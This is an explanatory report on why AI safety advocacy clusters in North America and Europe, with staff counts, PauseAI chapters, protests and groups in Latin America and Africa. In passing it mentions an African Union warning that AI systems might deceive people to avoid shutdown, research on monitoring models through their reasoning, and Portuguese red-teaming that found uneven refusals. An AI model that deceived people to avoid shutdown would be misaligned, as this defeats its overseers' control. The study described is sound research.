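# The geographic concentration of AI safety advocacy in North America and Europe

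## What counts as AI safety advocacy, and what makes it public-facing?

AI safety advocacy is the effort to persuade governments, companies and the public to act against severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its supporters worry, for instance, about an AI system that escapes human control, or one that helps somebody make a weapon that kills millions. Most of the organisations that do this work have their offices in North America and Europe, and few operate anywhere else. How concentrated the work appears depends a good deal on how one defines "AI safety", "advocacy" and "Global South". People use all three terms in several ways, and "AI safety" causes the most confusion.

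### Two meanings of AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish a narrow and a wide meaning of "AI safety". In the narrow sense, the field deals with catastrophes that future AI systems might cause. Many people in the field use the term this way. For example, the founders of the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers publish, said they created it mainly because powerful AI with the wrong goals may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. In the wide sense, AI safety includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from building or using AI, so research on biased software or lost privacy counts as much as research on rogue AI.

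Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the wide meaning of "AI safety" for practical reasons. They argue that how a field is defined affects which research gets priority and which experts policymakers listen to, and that a definition limited to catastrophe leaves out people who could reduce harm. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed research, warns that people who doubt predictions of human extinction may resist safety measures altogether if the two are always presented together.

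There is a fair case for using the wide meaning of AI safety to run a research field, but it helps less with finding out where one kind of campaign happens. Suppose a lawyer in Nairobi sues over a biased credit-scoring program while a campaigner in London demands a halt to work on superhuman AI. A map based on the wide meaning would show activity on both continents, even though only the London campaigner is working on loss of control. This report therefore uses "AI safety" narrowly, to mean work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as loss of human control or misuse that causes mass casualties. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes deaths or loss of control on a very large scale, and its extreme case is human extinction, or "existential risk". The drawback of the narrow meaning is that a country without a single AI safety group may still have dozens of people working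 hard on what AI does to its citizens.

Many of those people would say they work on AI ethics, which covers discrimination, unfair decisions, exploited workers and other harms that AI systems already cause. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), safety researchers treat making AI behave well as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. Some on the ethics side also argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now.

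The difference shows up in what the two groups publish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. The ethics papers focus on injustice and tangible harm, while the safety papers mostly concern risks anticipated from future AI capabilities. Both groups care about transparency and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and 95.4% fell into a group they label "disengagement". Only 32 papers aimed to discredit the other side. A paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest engagement score, and most papers on any subject don't mention neighbouring fields. The 95.4% figure is therefore better evidence that the two fields rarely discuss each other than that they are hostile.

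Digital-rights organisations are another neighbouring group. These civil-society bodies work on privacy, surveillance, discrimination and free expression, and many took up AI because governments and companies began using it for things the organisations already opposed.

What each camp asks for makes the differences easier to see. PauseAI, a campaign group that started in 2023, wants a binding international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced general-purpose AI until people know how to keep such systems under control. A typical demand from the ethics side appears in Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Chinasa Okolo wants developers to test AI on knowledge from outside the West, for example with the West African school-leaving examination or Brazil's national high-school exam, since many standard tests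 lean on American law and history. (Okolo files this under AI safety, in the wide sense, which is exactly the sort of overlap that makes counting hard.)

Digital-rights groups often campaign over who gets to make decisions about AI. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the United Nations launched a commission on AI in July 2026, with heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft among its members. Signatories of an open letter objected that the commission included no one from civil society or academia. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, shared the complaint and called a counter-summit titled "Not AI for Good".

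### Advocacy in private and in public

BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that runs courses on AI safety, defines advocacy as any activity that aims to influence decisions in political, economic or social institutions. This includes lobbying, protest, public education and drafting policy recommendations. BlueDot uses such a broad definition because people who write policy papers for a living sometimes dislike being called advocates, and its staff found that conversations went better once everyone agreed on what the word covered.

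This definition is so broad that advocates need to be sorted by audience. Some work with officials by briefing legislators, answering government consultations, drafting model laws and attending meetings. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, does this when it sends recommendations to the governments that host international AI summits. Others do public-facing advocacy, which addresses ordinary people and the media rather than officials or experts in private. They use protests, petitions, interviews, videos and town hall talks. Some cases fall in between, such as the open letter about the UN commission, which was addressed to an official but whose likely audience was newspaper readers. A sensible test is whether the work would fail if no member of the public saw it. A petition would, because it needs signatures, but a briefing to legislators would not.

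Field-building is a separate category that covers courses, fellowships and reading groups that bring people into AI safety work. Fellows may later become campaigners, but the fellowship itself mostly trains people who were already interested.

BlueDot's definition came out of conversations its staff had in 2025 with about 30 people who work on AI safety, mainly in the United Kingdom, at organisations ranging from think tanks to grassroots campaigns. The staff concluded that too few people do public-facing work, and almost every organisation wanted more of it. The reason they gave was that politicians lose nothing by ignoring AI, because most British people say they worry about it and support regulation, but far fewer treat it as a priority. Some interviewees also blamed the message, saying that campaigns that talk only about extinction leave people feeling helpless.

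The interviewees disagreed about how to use public support. Some saw a planned British AI bill as a rare opportunity, while others thought it would change little in the United States and might cause Britain's government to lose its privileged access to the companies' models. Several warned against rallying the public behind narrow policies without thinking through the consequences. But most agreed that it would help if voters cared more, even without a particular law to support.

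Thirty conversations in one country are thin evidence, and the people in them already believed in the cause. BlueDot also trains people for this work, so it has some interest in finding that the field needs such people. Still, the complaint fits what campaigners report elsewhere. According to the organisers of a PauseAI conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, the Belgian MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with their position and told them she needed to see more public support.

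Public-facing work is probably the hardest part of advocacy to do from abroad. An expert can fly to a capital, brief a minister in English and fly home, but it is much harder to run a petition drive or a phone-in radio campaign that way, because the work takes people who speak the language, know the local press and will still be there next month.

*The Four Roles of Social Activism*, by the American activist Bill Moyer, describes this division of labour as four roles and argues that a successful movement needs people in each. The citizen speaks from the mainstream of society and appeals to values that most people share. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who warns about AI in interviews as an eminent researcher, comes close to this role. The reformer works through parliaments and courts, as the staff of ControlAI do when they brief legislators. The change agent organises ordinary people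 over the long term, which is how PauseAI's leaders describe their job. The rebel protests and disrupts without violence, like the members of Stop AI who blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Moyer based the scheme on decades of watching movements, so it is only a practitioner's rule of thumb, and one organisation can play several roles.

### Who belongs to the Global South

The Global South is, roughly, the world's developing economies, whichever side of the equator they are on. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, defines developing economies in its *Classifications* as nearly all of Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. Some writers prefer "Global Majority", partly as a reminder of how many people live there. Okolo uses that term for much the same regions, though she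 names Central, South and Southeast Asia but not East Asia.

The gap in AI safety advocacy is only roughly a divide between North and South. Japan and South Korea are developed economies on UNCTAD's list, yet they too may have very little AI safety advocacy. UNCTAD's grouping, which is mainly geographical, counts the Gulf states as developing, although they are among the richer countries in the world. BRASA's *2026 WB classification* (2025), a copy of the World Bank's income list, puts Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia in the high-income group, with incomes of $13,935 or more per person. The region is also interested in AI. Okolo notes that the United Arab Emirates has put $500 million into AI and sponsors its own family of models, and that G42, an AI company there, published a safety framework for its most advanced systems in February 2025.

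China is the worst fit for the term "Global South", because UNCTAD classes it as a developing economy but it is home to some of the world's leading AI companies. Poverty alone doesn't explain where advocates work, since Tokyo and Doha are wealthy but don't have many. "Under-represented regions" is a clumsier phrase, but it covers every place with little AI safety advocacy, rich or poor, and leaves the reasons open.

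### The companies, the institutes and the summits

Advocates have a fairly small set of targets because only a handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, under a parent company in California. China's leading developers, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, work mainly from Hangzhou and Beijing. None of the leading developers is African or Latin American, so a campaigner in Lagos or Bogotá who wants to picket one has to travel to another continent.

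An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Britain set one up in 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. BlueDot's staff say it has more top safety researchers than anywhere else outside the frontier companies. India launched its own in January 2025, which Okolo counts as the first in a Global Majority country. These institutes do not campaign, and their staff are among the officials whom advocates try to reach.

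Governments also meet at a series of AI summits. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The next two were in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024 and in Paris, as the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. No summit since Bletchley has had "safety" in its title. An announcement from the Embassy of India, São Tomé, called New Delhi the first global AI summit in the Global South, but it also lists a Global AI Summit on Africa among the forerunners, so "first" presumably means first in this series. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, and the United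 Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

The AI summit series has no permanent organisation. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* describes informal rules, an improvised secretariat and agendas that each host sets. Advocates therefore have to start again with a new government each time, and a host that cares more about investment than catastrophic risk can plan the programme around that.

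The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a firmer basis because the General Assembly created it by resolution, after member states had promised it in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. It is open to every government, and civil society, companies and academics also attend. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists a first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and a second in New York in May 2027. The proposed themes on the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page include "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", help for developing countries with computing power and skills, and the technology's social, economic and cultural effects.

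## Where are the organisations, staff and protests?

No official register of AI safety workers exists, so every estimate of where they are relies on a hand-compiled list. All the lists put most of the field in North America and Europe, but they differ on the size of the majority. A list compiled in English is more likely to include a think tank in London than one in Jakarta.

### Paid staff

The fullest headcount is in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff worked on AI safety in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. About 500 did non-technical work, which covers policy research and work at government bodies as well as advocacy. McAleese found the organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches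 the web, and estimated each one's staff from its website.

McAleese did not sort the lists by country, but most of the organisations are easy to place. The non-technical list has 45 organisations with 489 staff. Four Chinese organisations, including Concordia AI in Beijing, have 35 of those staff, or 7%. Nearly all the others work for organisations in North America or Europe. The technical list has 70 entries with 645 staff, counting three groups that closed in 2024. Its only Chinese entry is a research group of ten at Peking University. Neither list has an organisation from Africa, Latin America or India.

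People who work in the field soon found mistakes in McAleese's figures. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley commented that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that openly call themselves AI safety groups. The same researcher said the Berkeley centre had 18 technical staff, not the 10 McAleese listed. Another commenter thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 staff listed for a Cambridge research centre did relevant work. A third asked why Good Ancestors, an Australian lobbying group, and two European think tanks, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations, were missing. The errors include both overcounts and undercounts across several continents, and China is probably the most undercounted.

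*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, still relied on McAleese's figures in mid-2026 to show how small the field is. McAleese had measured annual growth of about 21% in technical staff and 30% in non-technical staff. Extrapolating those rates gives a total of nearly 1,400 by the autumn of 2026.

Very few of these people are advocates. McAleese labels nine organisations "advocacy", and they have 79 staff, about a sixth of the non-technical total. One is a one-person international alliance, and the other eight are American or European. Even 79 may be too high, because it includes 20 people at PauseAI, some of whom are presumably volunteers. PauseAI announced in *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* (November 2025) that its organising director was leaving after a year as its first full-time employee.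 It is unlikely to have grown from one full-time employee to 20 in that year.

The CeSIA essay also includes an estimate of the number of advocates in the United States. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Washington advocacy group Center for AI Policy, counted about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates in American AI governance in 2025, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The count is based on job titles on organisations' websites and LinkedIn. It leaves out government employees, technical researchers and Green-Lowe's own staff of ten, who expected to lose their jobs for lack of funding. Adding those ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1.

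Green-Lowe wanted donors to fund more advocacy, and a high ratio supported that case. Nobody has calculated the same ratio for Europe or Asia. The absolute number is more useful here, because if the country with the most AI safety organisations has about 60 full-time advocates, a few dozen hires elsewhere would noticeably change the global distribution. Numbers in Europe are small too. The head of CeSIA guessed that perhaps five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about these risks. By contrast, a single climate network has more than 2,500 member organisations.

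### Organisations that campaign

A headcount gives most weight to large employers, and many campaign groups are tiny. Counting organisations gives each one equal weight. AISafety.com, a website that volunteers help to maintain, has a map of the field that sorts organisations by what they do. The version of 25 March 2026 lists 23 organisations under "Advocacy", including those also listed under another category.

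The map doesn't list home countries, but 15 of the 23 organisations are easy to place. Ten are in North America. Nine of those are in the United States, including the Future of Life Institute, Stop AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and one is in Canada, the AI Safety Foundation, a Geoffrey Hinton project. Five are in Europe: PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory in the Netherlands, ControlAI in London, CeSIA in Paris, and the Legal Safety Lab, which works through European courts and lawmakers.

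The remaining eight are hard to assign to a region. Some exist mainly online, and some, such as the Buddhism & AI Initiative, aim to work with communities worldwide. None of their descriptions mentions a base in Africa, Asia or Latin America. Even if all eight were based outside North America and Europe, the two regions would have at least 65% of the advocacy organisations on the map, and the true share is probably much closer to 100%.

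The tally depends on how organisations are categorised. The map files Good Ancestors under "Governance", although its entry calls it a lobbying organisation. It lists ALTER, an Israeli non-profit that does both research and advocacy, under research and governance. With those two included, 15 of the 17 organisations with a clear home are in North America or Europe. The map also includes an African-led research programme, a training group in the Philippines and an Argentine research non-profit, so its volunteers do look beyond North America and Europe, but they classed no organisation in those places as an advocate.

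### PauseAI's chapters

PauseAI is a better indicator of where public-facing work happens, because it is a federation of volunteer groups that anyone can join and it can start in a new country without hiring anyone. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht. In early 2026, its *About Us* page listed leaders for chapters in 13 countries, including the United Kingdom, whose leader appeared among the global staff.

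Eight of the 13 countries are in Europe: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Spain, Sweden, Czechia, Romania and Serbia. Two more, the United States and Canada, are in North America. The others are Australia, Kenya and Nigeria. None are in Latin America or Asia.

PauseAI's statements about its presence in Asia appear to conflict. Its November 2025 newsletter reported that volunteers had recently formed groups in India, Canada, Serbia and Romania, bringing the total to 15 countries, and were starting chapters in the Philippines and Nigeria. *Pause you leap*, a feature in the Indian science magazine Shaastra, also gives a total of 15 countries. But PauseAI's leaders wrote in a June 2026 appeal for funds that they had not yet built an organised presence in Asia and were still making contacts there.

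This is probably because of how chapters start. PauseAI's *National Groups* guide tells volunteers to open a project on the organisation's Discord chat server, contact the global team, and make a logo and some flyers. A "national group" can therefore be two or three people with a chat channel and an email address. PauseAI's staff page listed no Indian leader in November 2025, the month of the newsletter, or in early 2026. The later page includes the Nigerian group but not the Philippine one. Most likely, some Indians volunteered but did not form a working chapter, at least by June. The number of organised chapters in Asia should be counted as zero.

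A count of countries also does not show how much happens inside each one. PauseAI US's *Local Group Leader*, a recruitment notice, describes activity in 20 American cities. The United States alone has more local groups than there are countries with a PauseAI chapter leader.

### Protests

Campaigners against advanced AI have protested in more countries than they have chapters in. *Tomorrow, the largest AI safety protest ever* lists events planned for 21 October 2023 in San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. These seven cities are in six rich countries, of which only Australia is outside North America and Europe.

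Protests had spread more widely by May 2024, when PauseAI coordinated them in 13 countries before the AI summit in Seoul. It names six of the countries, which are the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. Protesters in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo joined in February 2025, before the Paris summit. PauseAI does not give attendance figures, and some of the protests were probably very small, since even the British chapter had never drawn 50 people to a protest by the start of 2025. Of the three participating countries in Africa and Latin America, only Kenya had a chapter leader on PauseAI's page a year later, and the protests in Brazil and Congo do not seem to have led to lasting organisations.

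London had by far the largest events. On 28 February 2026 PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against harms AI already causes, marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. PauseAI put the turnout at around 500 in a short announcement, but *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), written by the march's organisers, gives around 300. PauseAI's global leaders also used 300 when they asked for funds in June, and News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reports "more than 300". The lower figure is more credible, since organisers rarely have a reason to understate a crowd. The two groups turned out in equal numbers, so perhaps 150 people came with PauseAI.

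PauseAI UK marched again on 21 November 2026, this time from the BBC's offices to Downing Street. A News reported hundreds of marchers, while *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put the number at around 1,000. The British organisers say attendance has doubled roughly every seven months. From 300 marchers in February, that rate would give about 730 by late November, which fits either report.

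Mills also describes a march in London on 5 December that the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion organised with Pull the Plug. Hundreds of marchers wanted tighter control of AI and a halt to data centre expansion, partly for environmental reasons. The march would have looked much like an AI safety protest to a passer-by, but it doesn't count as one under a narrow definition of AI safety.

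The other protests of autumn 2026 follow the same geography. Eastman (2026) places September's events in San Francisco, in Bellevue near Seattle, and in Poland in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, a blog post hostile to the protesters. The movement is still very small in most Western countries. That same month, the German newspaper Walsroder Zeitung asked in *PauseAI* (2026) why worry about AI leads so few people to protest.

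### Research and study groups

Research is spread more widely than campaigning, at least if AI safety is defined broadly. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that 21% of academic articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 had an author at an American organisation, 12% at a Chinese one, 5% at a German one, and 4% each at British and Indian ones.

Among what appears to be the most-cited tenth of articles, the American share rises to 30% and the Chinese share to 16%, while India's falls to 2%. India's output grew by 1,481% over the period, compared with 66% for the United States, but Indian articles average 13 citations and American ones 48. Some of that gap may close, since newer articles have had less time to be cited.

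These shares are rough. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a machine-learning model picks out the articles, using a very broad definition that includes security and related concerns, and it makes mistakes. ETO also counts only articles with English titles and abstracts. In an earlier edition, which covered 2018 to 2023, American authors had 30% of about 45,000 articles, or some 13,500. The newer edition has only 11,829 American articles for 2019 to 2024, even though it drops an early year with few articles and adds a recent one with many. ETO's method or data probably changed between the two, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

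The differences are much larger per person. The United States has about 340 million people and produced 11,829 articles, or 35 per million people. India has about 1.45 billion people and produced 2,327, or 1.6 per million, so American organisations produced about 22 times as many per person. Income can explain only part of such gaps, because Japan is a rich country with a long record in computer science and produced only 7.5 articles per million people, compared with Britain's 36.

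*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) gives China nearly 36% of all AI publications in 2025, compared with less than 25% for the United States and the European Union combined. But ETO finds that Chinese researchers are less prominent in AI safety than in AI generally. Some of that difference must come from safety articles published only in Chinese, which ETO leaves out.

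Study groups seem to be the most widespread of all, though the evidence is weaker. AISafety.com has a directory, *In-person AI safety communities*, of groups that meet locally or online to discuss the subject. The head of CeSIA also founded ML4Good, which has run more than 20 short training camps in ten countries. A study group needs only a room, a reading list and someone to send the emails, so a listing proves little. A group can stop meeting long before anyone deletes its entry, and an online group has no meaningful location.

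### Does concentration rise with publicity or with cost?

The counts don't show geographic concentration increasing from research to policy work to public campaigning. One might expect that order, with research spread fairly evenly, because public-facing work is hard to do from abroad.

| Yardstick | Share in North America and Europe | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research staff, 2025 | about 98% of 645 | Chinese laboratories, academics without a safety label |
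| Non-technical staff, 2025 | about 93% of 489 | Chinese institutes, smaller policy groups |
| Advocacy organisations with a clear home, March 2026 | 15 of 15, or 15 of 17 with the Australian and Israeli groups | Groups that campaign only in other languages |
| PauseAI chapters, early 2026 | 10 of 13 countries | The size and activity of each chapter |
| AI safety articles from the ten leading countries, 2019–2024 | about 65% | Articles without an English abstract |

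On McAleese's lists technical research is about as concentrated as advocacy, and it is more concentrated than non-technical work as a whole. On ETO's count research looks far more international. The two disagree mainly because McAleese looked for organisations that work on severe risks, while ETO accepts almost anything connected with safety or security. A comparison of ETO's researchers with PauseAI's campaigners therefore measures a difference in definitions as well as a difference in geography. (ETO's 65% also counts an article twice if its authors work in two of the ten countries.)

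The geographic concentration of an activity matches its cost more closely than how public it is. Nearly all paid jobs, technical or lobbying, are in North America and Europe. PauseAI's chapters rely largely on unpaid work, and three of the 13 are elsewhere. One-day protests cost even less and have been held in Brazil and Congo, though neither country then gained a chapter leader. Expensive public events, such as a march of several hundred people through a capital or a conference inside the European Parliament, have so far happened only in the West.

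The five counts use different definitions, so they can't settle the question, and the chapter figure would not hold if chapters were weighted by membership. London has more PauseAI members than any other city, according to the British organisers. But the pattern makes some sense. Holding up a placard is just as public in Kinshasa as in London, but keeping a group going for years with a full-time organiser takes money that few people outside the West have received for this purpose.

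### What English-language lists leave out

Almost every count above depends on somebody finding an organisation in English. McAleese searched the web with English terms and tools. The volunteers at AISafety.com hear about new groups through a community that mostly writes in English. PauseAI coordinates through an English-speaking Discord server. A group in São Paulo that campaigned in Portuguese against dangerous AI models, and called its work "technology and democracy", could be well known to Brazilian journalists and appear on none of these lists.

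The bias would have to be huge to overturn the result for paid staff as a whole. McAleese's two lists total 1,134 people, of whom 45 work for the Chinese organisations. Nearly all of the other 1,089 are in North America or Europe, so the lists would need to have missed more than 1,000 people elsewhere for the rest of the world to match those two regions, even if they missed nobody in North America or Europe. China could account for perhaps a few hundred, given how much its universities publish, but it's hard to see where the rest would come from.

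The count of advocates is more fragile because it is so small. Fewer than 80 missing campaigners in other parts of the world would balance it, and English-language lists are likely to miss such people. A researcher in Seoul or Delhi usually publishes in English and so appears in ETO's data, but someone trying to persuade Korean or Hindi-speaking voters has every reason to use Korean or Hindi. The lists are therefore likely to be least reliable for public campaigning, and may make it look more Western than it is.

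PauseAI knows where its own chapters are without having to search for them, so its record is a partial check on counts that rely on searches. It still lists ten of its 13 chapters in the West, but its recruits come through the same English-speaking channels.

Before its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN received 1,534 written submissions from around the world. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports an exact-phrase search in which only 15 of them mentioned "superintelligence" and one mentioned "takeover". A reader objected that this missed people who described the danger in other words, and had a language model go through every submission. It found 108, about 7%, that raised loss of control or a similar concern. These included submissions from the African Union, which warned that AI systems might deceive people to avoid a shutdown, and South Korea's AI safety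 institute. Both are official bodies, not advocacy groups, but they show that some institutions outside the West are pressing governments on these risks, and that a search for the field's usual vocabulary can easily miss them.

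## Which AI safety groups exist in Latin America, Africa and Asia?

Dozens of small groups in Latin America, Africa and Asia work on catastrophic risk, but nearly all teach students or do research, and only a few try to reach the public. Sri Lanka AI SGE's *Worldwide AI Safety Community*, a web page by a Sri Lankan group for AI safety, governance and ethics, gives a total of 77 local AI safety groups. At least 25 are in Europe and 18 in North America. Africa has 12, Asia and the Pacific 10, Latin America 8 and the Middle East 4. About 44% of the groups are therefore outside North America and Europe, a far higher share than for paid work of any kind.

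The page gives no method for the count. Many of these groups have described themselves only on their own websites or on Manifund, a site where projects ask for donations. Groups seeking money have a reason to describe their work favorably, and a figure for "members" is sometimes the number of people in a WhatsApp chat.

### Latin America

In June 2026 a Brazilian researcher mapped Latin America's work on catastrophic risk from AI, leaving aside the much larger body of work on AI ethics and regulation. The main finding was that the region trains people in AI safety but has almost nowhere for them to work in the field afterwards. Students can find courses, hackathons and short fellowships, though the oldest training programme dates only from 2022. No university in the region has a laboratory with permanent posts for research on controlling advanced AI. The region lacks what the researcher calls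 "anchors", meaning permanent, funded institutions that can employ people and keep work going. The map covers Brazil most fully and has little on Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean, so it may miss groups there.

The largest group is probably the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), which Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo co-founded in 2024. It recruits mostly around the University of Buenos Aires. According to BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, a 2026 appeal for donations, its WhatsApp group has more than 250 members, and 50 to 80 people come to its monthly social events, about half of them newcomers. More than 80 people have taken its courses. Members also meet to recreate recent safety experiments in code. Some have since published papers, for instance on whether people can monitor an AI model by reading its written reasoning.

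BAISH's community also started AI Safety Argentina (AISAR), the closest thing in the region to a structured path from student to researcher. BAISH's *Our Programs* describes a six-month, part-time scholarship for advanced students, who spend 20 hours a week on a research project and receive $600 a month (about $7 an hour) plus money for computing. AISAR began with a $77,000 grant in March 2025. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) says the grant was for a programme at the university's computer science institute, where established researchers would mentor scholars. Six scholars took part in the second half of 2025, and the next round has 15 places.

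Sixteen volunteers run BAISH. Its grants can't pay for salaries, so the directors have hired a part-time operations manager and some community managers with their own money. In its 2026 appeal, BAISH asked for up to $45,000, enough for two and a half senior posts for six months. One of the new hires would set up a think tank to advise Argentine politicians. For now, the group's main audience is students and young professionals. It has an Instagram profile but doesn't petition or protest.

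BAISH has helped at least five of its members into full-time AI safety jobs, at organisations such as 80,000 Hours, a British careers charity, and Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons. None of the employers it names is Argentine. Some of these members may work remotely from Buenos Aires, but their salaries and projects still come from organisations abroad.

Brazil has several groups, but the one with the most money, Condor Camp, had closed by June 2026. It was a residential summer programme where Brazilian students discussed existential risk. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $301,197 for it, and Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp Summer Program for Brazilian Students 2024* (2024) lists a second grant of $652,465. ImpactRio, a Brazilian student group, reported that 11 of its members applied and five got in, along with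 six other students it had told about the camp.

Two Brazilian organisations are still active and have different audiences. AI Safety Brazil teaches about the whole range of AI harms, from biased software to catastrophe. *Comunidades & Organizaciones*, a Spanish-language directory, lists the group as the country's largest AI safety network and places it in the São Paulo region. CEGIA, a centre for the study of AI governance, has helped bring safety into Brazilian policy debates. Its director of strategy, Luis Enrique Urtubey, is an expert on the country's AI bill and also advises BAISH on its planned think tank.

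These groups have to enter a crowded policy debate. A Brazilian who has worked on the effects of AI for about three years complained, in response to the June map, that arguments about an AI law, a national strategy, misinformation and social media all get mixed together. This left the person unable to decide where to help.

Mexico lost the region's other well-known programme, the AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. The fellowship had drawn participants from as far away as Africa. AI Safety Mexico, still listed as active in the Spanish-language directory, adapts AI safety courses to Mexican conditions and runs VIGÍA, a project that tracks the country's AI regulation. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a research organisation on global catastrophic risks, also publishes in Spanish. It studies Latin America from an office in Spain, so it would appear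 as European on a map of headquarters.

In Colombia, a single volunteer organised the Bogotá site of a weekend hackathon that Apart Research ran for the Global South in mid-2026. Teams had 48 hours to write a short report on AI safety or governance. The volunteer, a political scientist who had never been to a hackathon, organised the site for AI Safety Colombia in six weeks, working evenings and weekends around a full-time job. *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* reports that 179 people applied and 33 came. Of those, 25 submitted a report, most of them with no previous experience of AI safety research. The weekend cost about $3,430, or $104 per participant, not counting the organiser's unpaid time.

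Bogotá's teams won four of the 13 prizes and honourable mentions, from a field of 216 entries. That is impressive for beginners, though the six winning places were divided by region, so the Colombian winners had to beat only other Latin Americans. The weekend's lasting effect is less clear. Bogotá's organiser has since held a picnic, posted job openings in a WhatsApp group and begun talks about a research group. The organiser says that participants want to continue, but that a part-time volunteer can't keep them going.

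### Fit in, build parallel or reshape

The Brazilian researcher sorts the region's work by the attitude, or "posture", that people take towards the institutions of richer countries.

Fitting in means moving local talent into laboratories, fellowships and think tanks that already exist elsewhere. Examples include BAISH's placements and the Latin Americans who now do policy research at institutes in Britain and the United States. Building in parallel means creating the region's own models, computing power and expertise, on the theory that a country can't shape a technology it doesn't possess. The clearest example is LatamGPT, an open language model coordinated by Chile's national AI centre and trained on regional text in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages. The project is mainly about sovereignty and representation, and the researcher found no systematic safety tests of the model.

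Reshaping means taking foreign ideas and methods apart and making something new from them. The researcher borrows the term *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, from the Brazilian modernists of the 1920s. It describes an artist who digests a foreign model instead of copying or rejecting it.

The researcher favours reshaping and gives MiJaBench, a test from the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil, as the best example. Developers of AI models often try to trick their own systems into breaking safety rules, a method called red-teaming. The Goiás team red-teamed models in English and Portuguese, using harmful requests aimed at different minority groups. They found that a model may refuse a request about one group but comply with the same request about another.

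Under a narrow definition of AI safety, hateful text about minorities doesn't count as a catastrophic harm, so MiJaBench is at best an indirect contribution. It could still count because safeguards often weaken in languages with little training data. A safeguard that fails for hate speech in Portuguese might also fail when somebody asks in Portuguese for help with a weapon. Portuguese speakers are well placed to check this, but MiJaBench doesn't test for it.

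Latin American governments have gone less far in this direction. Most of the region's AI bills follow the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk. As of June 2026, none contained a rule on loss of control, and no government in the region ran an AI safety institute. Two Brazilian think tanks, CEBRI and ITS-Rio, have proposed an institute designed for a country that uses frontier models but doesn't build them. The institute would advise rather than regulate, and at that point it had no budget or legal mandate.

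Some people in the region doubt that staying there is the best use of a career. One reader of the map, who had studied the options for young Chileans, commented that people strongly prefer local projects but that most of the best opportunities to reduce the risk are in the United States, China, Britain or the European Union. If that is right, BAISH's habit of sending people abroad is a success. The counterargument is that each departure removes someone who might have trained the next group, and that a region without senior people will keep depending on volunteers.

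Latin American groups do little to persuade voters, and none of the three postures is a plan for doing so. Brazil had a protest in May 2024. PauseAI's *Next International Protest* lists 18 cities for events planned for February 2025, none of them in the region.

### Africa

PauseAI's only chapters in the three regions are in Kenya and Nigeria, which makes them the clearest cases of public campaigning there.

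Seth Momanyi leads PauseAI Kenya, which began in February 2025. After a volunteer donated 122 square metres of office space in Nairobi, the group asked donors to fund desks, chairs, an internet router, a backup power supply, a printer and a laminator. It planned at least five workstations and room for ten volunteers, who would print flyers and translate campaign material into Kiswahili. Translation could widen the audience a good deal, since most writing on catastrophic risk is in English and people speak Kiswahili across much of East Africa.

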